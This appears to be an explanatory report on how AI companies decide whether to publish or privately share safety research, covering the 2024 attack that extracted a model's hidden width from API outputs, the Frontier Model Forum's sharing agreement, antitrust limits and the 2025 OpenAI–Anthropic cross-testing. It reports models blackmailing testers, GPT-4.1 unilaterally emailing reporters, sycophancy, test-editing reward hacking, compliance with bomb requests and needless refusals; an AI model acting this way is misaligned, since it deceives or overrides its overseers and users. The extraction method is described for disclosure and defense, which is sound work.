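*On closed-door AI safety research* collects seven anecdotes from people who work or have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Several are anonymous, and they partly conflict.

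Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025, after leaving OpenAI, that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work went unpublished. He saw more focus on practical risks, such as hate speech and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but added that he might be unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risks.

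A former policy researcher said OpenAI had added steps to its approval process and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

The two Anthropic accounts are more favorable. In late 2023 one employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though it did not publish everything. More recently, a senior researcher said staff were generally very free to publish and weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

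French-Owen and Gao may both be right, since French-Owen was describing safety work as a whole and Gao a small part of it. Together their accounts fit the prediction that companies keep practical, commercially useful safety work private and publish more about remote dangers. Adler's experience fits less well, and suggests that companies also worry about how a finding will look.

Anthropic's experience shows why a company might withhold safety findings. One commenter recalled that many news articles attacked Claude after Anthropic reported that it had blackmailed people in tests and had contacted the authorities about users it suspected of crimes. The commenter thought the press had punished the only company that was openly publishing such research. Another replied that Anthropic had seemed to present contacting the authorities as desirable, though others pointed out that Anthropic's report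 had called it concerning.

The post argues that most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, rather than because a company is hoarding it. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort, and a team under pressure may prefer to apply its finding to the next model. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements to published methods, and researchers don't consider these worth a paper. A company may also hold back an early result until it is sure, to avoid raising a false alarm. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

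These explanations matter for sanitization because it addresses only some of them:

| Reason for not publishing | Would removing capability secrets help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The fix would improve a rival's product | Only if the useful part can be separated from the improvement | Payment or a legal duty to share |
| The company wants to be known as the safest | No | A reputation for sharing |
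| The company wants a head start on future regulation | No | A legal duty to share |
| An unsolved problem, or a fix the company finds too expensive, would look bad | No | Private or anonymous sharing |
| The details would help an attacker | No, since those details are a different kind of secret | Sharing with vetted recipients |
| Nobody has time to write it up | No, sanitizing adds work | Short, informal research notes |

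Private sharing, through a channel such as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for exchanging safety information), helps most when a company fears embarrassment. The post's author suggested that lawyers and press officers might approve sharing research on existential risk with other laboratories more readily than publishing it. But private sharing does not ease a fear of competition, because the recipients are the company's competitors.

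### Why sharing might pay

Companies arguably have an economic reason to share safety research even while they hide capability research. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude can, and the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic can't easily prove that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare. The customer may stop trusting AI models altogether, and Anthropic then loses business because of its rival's mistake. In the worst case, a catastrophe leaves every AI company without customers.

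A simple inequality shows what the argument depends on. Suppose sharing a finding lowers the chance of a serious failure at a rival by Δ*p*. If that failure happened, the sharing company would lose business worth *T*, because customers trusted all AI less, and gain business worth *S* from customers who left the rival. If sharing costs the company an advantage worth *C*, it gains from sharing when

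$$\Delta p\,(T - S) > C$$

Suppose sharing would cut a rival's chance of a serious failure from 5% to 3%, and that the failure would cost the sharing company $2 billion in lost trust but bring it $500 million in new customers. The expected benefit of sharing is 0.02 × $1.5 billion, or $30 million, so the company should share if the advantage it gives up is worth less than that. If the gain from new customers were larger than the loss of trust, the company would profit from its rival's failures and have no commercial reason to prevent them. These figures are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

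The argument works best for rare and serious failures. It works badly for failures that customers can easily compare, such as refusals of harmless requests, because customers can choose the better model. The argument also implies that companies will spend too little on safety, since each pays the full cost of its research while its competitors get part of the benefit.

A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* argued that a business customer would pay for a model that doesn't embarrass it, but not for one that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction, because everyone bears that risk whichever model the customer buys. If so, a company gains little by keeping research on catastrophic risk to itself. The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks is a nuisance to a business and could also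 be an early sign of something much worse.

Self-driving cars offer a partial, discouraging test of this argument. Crashes are public and frightening, so one company's failure could easily damage trust in all of them. Participants in Sandhaus and colleagues' study recognized that their companies would benefit from sharing, yet the companies still kept their crash data private. But a crash dataset reveals far more about a company's technology than a well-edited research paper does, so *C* may be smaller for AI developers.

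Some AI developers act as the argument predicts. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that after the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said competition shouldn't prevent collaboration on safety. OpenAI has even disclosed capability information for a safety purpose. In November 2026 it released figures on its pretraining progress (pretraining is the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) alongside a call for common limits on AI development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

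### Evidence that would decide the question

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests comparing how many safety papers and other papers each laboratory publishes over time. If companies share safety work to protect trust in the industry, their safety papers should hold steady while their capability papers decline. DeepMind's stricter rules allow a useful before-and-after comparison, especially if researchers also count papers from laboratories that did not change their rules.

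Counting papers would not be enough, because a fall in safety papers could mean that staff were hoarding findings, had less time to write, or had found less. Researchers would need to know what the companies finished and did not publish. For a sample of internal findings, an auditor could record when the team finished the work, who outside the company received it, and why the company held back the rest. The explanations predict different patterns:

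- **Hoarding.** The withheld findings are mostly ones that would improve a rival's product, and the company does not share them privately either.
- **Protecting trust in the industry.** The company shares what it knows about rare and serious failures, at least with other developers, and keeps mainly what customers can see and compare.
- **Lack of time.** The withheld findings are mostly minor or half-finished, whatever their commercial value, and the company shares more when it accepts short notes in place of full papers.

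The post also proposes that outside auditors examine companies' safety research under confidentiality agreements. Such an audit depends on what the companies let the auditors see and publish, which OpenAI and Anthropic were both negotiating with outside evaluators in October 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working inside one company would take proprietary information to another. One proposed safeguard was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

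Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence a month earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information but allows evaluators to say whether it made major redactions. A company with a right of approval could have a passage removed without readers knowing.

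## A vulnerability disclosure that withheld one number

In March 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities showed that customers of some commercial language models could work out a secret dimension of those models from their outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explained why this worked, what it cost and how to prevent it, but left out the dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo models at the company's request. A second team studying the same flaw at the same time published an estimate of the missing number, which makes the case an unusually direct test of whether a redaction worked.

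The dimension is the model's *width*, the length of the list of numbers the model uses to summarize a text. Wider models usually have more parameters. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096, and the 65-billion-parameter version has a width of 8,192. OpenAI and Google both treated such details as secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave no information about the model's size, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models.

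### Why outputs reveal the width

To choose the next token, or word fragment, a language model first summarizes the text so far in a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. Its final layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of numbers to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the summary has numbers. LLaMA, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

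Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its summary consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and its final layer turns them into the four scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b*). Three different texts might give these results:

| Summary inside the model | Scores that come out |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

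The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second, and any further list will also be a combination of the first two. Someone who sees only the right-hand column can therefore tell that each list of four scores comes from just two numbers.

The general argument is the same. Write *n* outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then

$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

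where *W* is the final layer, with one row per token and *h* columns, and *H* holds the *n* summaries. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none can be built from the others. It equals *h* if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*, which requires at least *h* outputs and is nearly always true of large models once there are enough of them.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by computing singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the last real direction, and the position of the drop gives the model's width. They tested this on six models whose widths were public, and the estimate was within one of the true width for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757 because at normal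 precision it effectively used only that many dimensions.

The same mathematics recovers the final layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. It probably can't recover the earlier layers, because they include steps that are not simple multiplication, and so a competitor probably couldn't use it to copy a whole model.

### What the researchers published

The researchers tested five OpenAI models. OpenAI confirmed that all five measured widths were correct, but the paper gives only three of them.

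| Item | Published? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The rank argument and ways to exploit it | Yes | Included versions for more restricted interfaces |
| Costs | Yes, as upper limits | Under $20 for the whole final layers of ada and babbage; under $200 for the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model and an estimated $2,000 at most for its final layer |
| Defenses | Yes | For example, removing the option that made the attack practical, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens |
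| Widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 | Yes | 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536 |
| Widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models | No | OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold them |
| The extracted data | No | The researchers deleted it |

OpenAI had never confirmed the sizes of the three older models either, but it had deprecated them, and the researchers judged that publishing the models' widths would do no harm. Secrecy therefore depended on the model's age as well as on the kind of information.

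### How the disclosure worked

The researchers followed *responsible disclosure*, telling the affected developer about the flaw and allowing time to fix it before publishing. This practice is common in software security but more awkward between AI developers, because the people who find the flaw may work for a competitor. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors were at Google DeepMind and one was at OpenAI.

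A companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The team thought of the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial models. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day waiting period, OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024, and the team then published.

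They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. Anthropic, for example, had never offered the option the attack relied on, so its interface was safe from this method.

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models. They chose the five models because these were the only commercial ones for which they could get permission in advance, so the paper gives no width for Google's PaLM-2, although Google's interface had the same flaw.

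Deleting the data slightly limited the research. The researchers later found a way to tell which of two common methods a model uses to keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The test worked on ada and babbage, but they could not try it on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted those outputs. The deletion therefore also protected a second architectural detail, which nobody had considered when agreeing to delete the data.

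Withholding the width kept it from the public and from other competitors, but the researchers at Google DeepMind had already measured it and heard OpenAI confirm it. OpenAI had to trust them not to pass it on to colleagues at Google.

The changes to the interface made it less useful to customers. The attack combined a feature that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely with one that showed them the probabilities of the top tokens. OpenAI kept both features but stopped the first from affecting the probabilities the second displayed. OpenAI still documents the first feature in its help pages. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had used the combination to track the probabilities of particular tokens noticed the change and asked for a way around it.

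### Whether the number stayed secret

The second team measured gpt-3.5-turbo before OpenAI made its change. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reports on nearly 6,000 outputs collected at the University of Southern California between February 1 and 19, 2024. The singular values of those outputs dropped sharply between the 4,600th and 4,650th.

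This was odd, since developers usually choose a width that is a power of two or a sum of such powers. The obvious candidates were 4,096 (2¹²) and 4,608 (2¹² + 2⁹). Finlayson and colleagues thought 4,096 more likely because errors in the data can only make the width look larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would make 4,096 look like 4,600. They guessed from the width that the model had around 7 billion parameters, but warned that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

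They published this estimate in March 2024, the same month as Carlini and colleagues' paper. OpenAI's competitors could therefore read a plausible value for the missing number almost as soon as they learned that it was missing. But they could not be sure the value was right, because the estimate depended on a judgment about errors and was for a newer version of the model than the one Carlini and colleagues had tested. OpenAI had neither confirmed the estimate nor disclosed the exact value.

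Carlini and colleagues could not have prevented this by removing anything from their paper, because Finlayson and colleagues had finished collecting their data before that paper came out. The underlying limit on outputs was also well known, and other researchers had described it in 2018 as a problem for model quality. People could also guess a model's size in other ways, such as by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models of known size, as someone did for OpenAI's models in 2021.

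If a company's customers can measure a number, removing it from a report keeps it secret only until one of them does. The weights on the reward signals in the sycophancy case are better protected, since nobody has a comparable way to infer them from a model's answers. Before negotiating over a redaction, a company should ask how hard it would be for an outsider to find the value without the report.

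Leaving out the width would have achieved very little if the paper had appeared before OpenAI changed its interface, because any reader could have measured it for less than $200. The change made the measurement more expensive but not impossible, as the companion post acknowledges. Finlayson and colleagues argued that their own faster method weakened this protection further.

### Whether the costs gave it away

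The published costs could have let readers infer the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. Recovering a model's final layer takes roughly one full list of scores for each dimension, so the cost rises with the width. Carlini and colleagues used the true width to estimate the cost for gpt-3.5-turbo. If they had published that figure to the nearest dollar, a reader who knew the price of one list could have divided the figure by that price to estimate the width.

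They wrote only that it would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues provide a price to compare this with, since they estimate that 4,096 lists would cost $512 using a method that they say corresponds to Carlini and colleagues' own. That is 12.5 cents per list, and at that price $2,000 buys 16,000 lists:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000}{\$0.125} = 16{,}000$$

So the published figure rules out widths above about 16,000, which is almost no help, because even the largest GPT-3 model had a width of only 12,288, according to a user in another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. Prices differ between versions of a model, but even at twice the price the limit would be 8,000, nearly double Finlayson and colleagues' estimate. Rounding the cost upward hid the width while still showing other developers that the attack was cheap enough to worry about.

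### How much the number was worth

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that the width was worth hiding. They argued that knowing it does not let a competitor improve its own model, because the training data, the human feedback and many engineering choices remain hidden. They thought their work's most dangerous consequence might be to make copying methods that need full outputs, including some forms of distillation, about 25 times cheaper. That danger came from the published method, not the withheld number.

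They even saw advantages in the leak. Each model's outputs are confined to its own set of directions, which works as a signature. Customers could use it to check which model a company is really serving, or to detect unannounced changes to the model. On this view, closing the leak also removes a way for customers to check on the company. Carlini and colleagues put more weight on security, because extracting parts of a commercial model might lead to attacks that extract more.

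*What do your logits know?* (2026) later reported that a model's top scores can also reveal attributes the query did not ask about, with better-than-chance accuracy even from the top 20 alone. Changing one feature of an interface therefore doesn't prove that its outputs are safe.

### Why this finding was easy to separate

Defenders did not need the one secret value, the width of OpenAI's model. To protect its own model, a developer had to know that the flaw existed, which features caused it and roughly how much an attack would cost. It already knew its own model's width, so it could run the method on its own interface and check the result. Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces, which is the best evidence that recipients could act on what they received.

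The fix also couldn't help a competitor build a stronger model, because it changed what the interface displayed, not how the model was trained. Both companies had an unusually good reason to cooperate, since the flaw exposed their own secrets. They might have acted more slowly if the harm had fallen mainly on the public.

Many safety findings are harder to separate from capability secrets. The cause of the sycophancy failure was part of OpenAI's training method, and the whole RLHF method was valuable to competitors, so OpenAI could not simply withhold one detail in either case.

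A safety team may need a specific number, such as the training step at which the model in the invented report began to cheat. A company could round it, as Carlini and colleagues rounded their costs, and write that the cheating began "after a few hundred steps". Rounding would work only if the figure were still precise enough for the safety team but too vague to help the rival.

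## The Frontier Model Forum agreement: limits on topic and on use

The researchers who measured the width of OpenAI's models had to decide for themselves which companies to notify and what to leave out. A standing agreement can settle such questions in advance. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed one for sharing information about the safety and security of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later.

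The agreement limits which topics members may share information about and what recipients may do with that information. The second restriction, a *use limit*, is an alternative to sanitization because it lets a company share a detail with commercial value on the condition that nobody exploits that value. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the full text.

### What members may share

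The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in a model. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate and the technical signs of an attack.
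- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause harm on a large scale. Examples are help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

The Forum's standing page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed the same categories in June 2026. Sharing is voluntary, and nothing in the summaries requires members that receive information to share their own.

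The flaw that exposed the width of OpenAI's models would clearly qualify as a vulnerability. The agreement is less clear about mistakes that developers make in training. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let scoring models read reasoning traces, and other developers would have benefited from a warning. This error might count as a weakness that compromises a model's safety, but the Forum's examples of such weaknesses are all attacks by outsiders, and the error involved neither an attacker nor a dangerous ability.

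In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

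The Forum itself reported all these results. Its longer account of the agreement, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but doesn't identify any of the improvements or say how many items members shared. In the case of the width, outsiders could see that Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces. The Forum's members may have made equally useful changes, but there is no public evidence to check this against.

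### The case for a narrow agreement

The Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope. It says that well-defined topics let it bring together the teams working on a particular problem and give them information they can use. A vague mandate could send those teams too many reports of little value. It could also leave important information unsent, because nobody would be responsible for receiving it.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear competitors, lawsuits or regulators. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies a government body of a serious event. If mentioning a near miss to other members created a legal duty to report it, companies would mention fewer of them.

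These are good reasons for a company to join, but they also mean that the agreement's scope depends partly on what members are comfortable sharing. The Forum worked out the categories with its members' experts and lawyers. That process will tend to leave out the topics companies least want to discuss, even when rivals' safety teams need information about them.

The agreement also has few members. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It still had six members in June, according to its executive director's testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), and there appear to have been no reports of new members or changed rules since then. xAI is therefore outside the agreement, as are Xiaomi and the other Chinese developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are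 planning a separate body to set safety standards, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What recipients may do

The Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses. To see how they work, suppose one member finds 500 prompts that get several models to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and shares them with another. The left column below gives the Forum's categories, and the right column gives invented examples.

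| Permitted use | What the recipient could do with the prompts |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Find out who has been sending similar prompts, and profile them |
| Safe development of models | Generate thousands of variations and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what staff should do if such a prompt succeeds |
| Model evaluations | Measure how often its model gives a dangerous answer |
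| Safeguards | Improve the filter that blocks dangerous requests |
| Safety research | Study why the prompts work |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal rules on when a model is safe to release |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Set an alarm for similar prompts in future |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check which of its own products the prompts can get past, and repair them |

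Recipients may use shared information only within these categories. A recipient therefore could not advertise that its model resists prompts that defeat a competitor's model, or use a shared prompting technique to make its own model better at ordinary biology questions.

A rule about purpose is difficult to apply when the same change serves two purposes. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions usually blocks some harmless ones too. The recipient could use the 500 prompts to draw a more precise boundary, so that its model stops more attacks and refuses fewer students. The agreement permits this as an improved safeguard, but the change also makes the product more attractive.

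The wording on use also leaves room for interpretation. Six of the nine descriptions restrict use with "solely", "only" or "limited to". The description of safety research has no such phrase, and it covers work that enables "independent capability and safety evaluations". RLHF began as safety research, so a company that received an equally valuable method under that description could argue that it was free to develop it further. The topic limit would probably have kept RLHF out of the channel, since a training method is not a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability. The agreement therefore protects valuable methods mainly by limiting which topics companies share, rather than how they use what they receive.

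### Whether anyone could enforce the use limit

Use limits are easier to apply to files than to ideas. A company can store the 500 prompts on a restricted server, record who opens them and delete them afterwards. But if some of the prompts work by making the model plan its answer in an unusual way, an engineer who has read them may use that technique in a product a year later without remembering where it came from. Keeping the prompts within a safety team reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people change teams and employers.

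Misuse would also be hard to detect. The sender sees only the recipient's finished model, and any improvement in it could have many explanations, including that the recipient had the same idea independently. The sender could give each recipient a slightly different set of prompts so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source, but this would not show whether a recipient had learned from the prompts.

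Some members also own stakes in others. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. When a company shares a detail with all six members, disclosure to some of them may therefore harm it more than disclosure to others.

A use limit can influence behavior even if nobody can fully enforce it. Staff know what they may not do, and a company's lawyers have a reason to approve sharing. Members also deal with one another repeatedly, so they could stop sharing with a company caught breaking the rules. How much this deters misuse depends on terms the Forum has not published. Its summaries don't cover audits, penalties, or what happens to shared information when a member leaves.

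The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property, but hasn't explained how. Until it does, a cautious company would share only information whose misuse would do it little harm. It would still remove sensitive details from a report before sending it, and treat the use limit as a second layer of protection.

### What antitrust law treats as sensitive

Exchanging information with competitors also carries a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Companies that know one another's plans can avoid competing without discussing it. For example, a company that knows its rival's next model is a year away has less reason to hurry or cut its prices. Courts judge most collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

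The most relevant official guidance is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies thought companies could usually share technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. They considered commercial information, such as prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans, more sensitive.

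The article applies the same distinction to AI. Sharing discrete vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resembles sharing cybersecurity data. Discussing model capabilities, release dates and investment in training carries more legal risk, because these topics concern what a company will sell and when.

Much of the information that is sensitive under antitrust law is therefore also a capability secret, so removing it can solve both problems. In the invented report about a model that edited its tests, a competitor could estimate the cost of the run from the number of training attempts. Deleting that number would protect the secret and avoid sharing cost information with rivals.

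Capabilities of concern are the hardest category to share without revealing capability secrets. A developer that warns other members about an unreleased model's skill at cyberattacks also tells them about a future product. It could reveal less by describing the dangerous ability and the test that found it, while leaving out the release date and the model's other abilities. But its rivals would still learn that such a model exists.

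Antitrust lawyers have other remedies, but not all of them suit safety findings. WilmerHale's *Ryan Danks, John O'Toole And Nancy Stephen Examine Antitrust Risks* (2026) discusses settlements in the Justice Department's cases over Agri Stats and the rent-setting software company RealPage. Among other things, the settlements required companies to aggregate data and let it age. Aggregation could work for some safety statistics, such as the share of all members' training tasks that have loopholes. Aging works badly because a warning about a new jailbreak is most useful on the day someone discovers the jailbreak.

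### Legal developments in 2026

Companies had little current guidance in 2026. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

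The debate intensified in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a joint slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspected that an exemption combined with regulation would protect the leading companies from competition.

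A joint slowdown is legally much riskier than sharing a list of jailbreaks, because a slowdown restricts what companies produce. Officials were less concerned about ordinary safety cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

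In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about coordinated slowdowns also opposed an exemption. Several did want guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

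Federal guidance would not remove the risk entirely, because states and private plaintiffs can also sue. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia told the agencies that they oppose industry-specific exceptions and singled out information sharing as an area to watch. On September 18, a group of AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The plaintiffs cite Amodei's call and other executives' public support for it. The case concerns the alleged slowdown, not the exchange of safety findings, but it could make companies more cautious about any private contact.

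Antitrust law also differs in Europe. In a discussion of pricing software, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that European enforcers can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. A channel that satisfies the Justice Department might therefore need changes before members could use it in Europe.

### The exchange on distillation attempts

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum's channel to exchange information about "adversarial distillation", meaning distillation that breaks the terms of service of the company whose model is copied (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, carried in Hindustan Times). The companies wanted to detect attempts, identify the people responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined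 to comment.

This fits the agreement's category of threats because it concerns unauthorized use of a model. The companies have not described what they exchange, but they say the volume of large data requests shows the scale of the problem. It would probably be useful to share patterns of requests and details of the accounts that send them. These records reveal little about how the victim trains its models, but they do identify customers, and the agencies treated customer information as sensitive in 2014.

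The exchange also has a mixed purpose, since it can both protect the public and help three leading companies defend themselves against cheaper competitors. Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, which makes distillation a danger to the public. Distillation also reduces the companies' profits, and US officials have estimated the loss at billions of dollars a year, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

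Bloomberg's sources said the companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Later that month, an interviewer asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the exchange. He declined to discuss it specifically but said his team monitors such matters and is open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In June, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

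### Why threat data is easier to share

The known exchanges suggest that companies share information about attackers more readily than findings about their own models. The Forum's specific examples all involve jailbreaks, security flaws, misuse or protection against them, and none describes a member telling its rivals about a failure that arose while training its own models.

There are several likely reasons. Threat data mostly describes what an outsider did, whereas OpenAI could not explain its sycophancy failure without describing its reward signals. The recipient can often use threat data, such as a list of prompts to run, without much background, while a training failure may make sense only to someone who knows how the developer built the model. Reporting an attack is also less embarrassing than admitting a mistake.

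Companies also have more incentive to share warnings about attackers than fixes for their own models. An attacker blocked by one company can move to another, so all of them benefit from recognizing the same methods. Sharing a warning gives up little, because knowing about an attacker rarely improves a rival's product. But a company that explains how it stopped its model from reward hacking may help a rival build a better coding model. The 2014 statement also provides a legal precedent for sharing information about threats, but not for discussing unreleased models.

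The pattern could partly reflect what the Forum chooses to mention, because a jailbreak collection is safer to announce than a member's training error. Companies also have less need for a private channel to share findings they are willing to publish, as Anthropic did with its study of reward hacking. The channel could be most useful for findings that companies consider too embarrassing or dangerous to publish. The Forum could show whether members share such findings by reporting how many shared items concern attacks and how many concern failures in members' own models. Combined totals for all six members would reveal little about any one of them.

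## What OpenAI and Anthropic could see when they tested each other's models

A company that doesn't want to describe its own model's failures can still let a competitor look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on August 27. Neither company had to explain how it trained its models. The testers found many failures but could rarely tell what had caused them, and Anthropic could not use any test that required reading the OpenAI models' reasoning traces.

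The two companies cooperated despite a dispute. Earlier in August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

### The models, the access and the tests

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six models. Both companies used the public API, the interface that lets outside programmers send prompts to a model and receive its outputs. Each also relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's tests, so the testers could see responses that a customer might not.

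Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests. The most labor-intensive one used Claude to test the other models:

1. The researchers started from 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore.
2. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals played the user and invented the surroundings, such as files and tools.
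3. The model under test responded. There were about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.
4. Claude Opus 4 scored each conversation for behaviors such as sycophancy, usually without knowing which model it was scoring.

In one conversation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than the slums. When executives tried to reverse its changes, it emailed reporters. Nobody had told it to do this, but the Claude tester had left a list of press contacts for it to find.

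OpenAI (2025) mostly used fixed sets of prompts. One set contained 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. OpenAI also ran 13 staged tasks 100 times each. It had designed these tasks with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to tempt the model to break a rule and then lie about it.

| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied, even with requests for bomb recipes or attack plans; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
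| Anthropic | Needless refusals | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy | A problem to some degree for every model except o3 |
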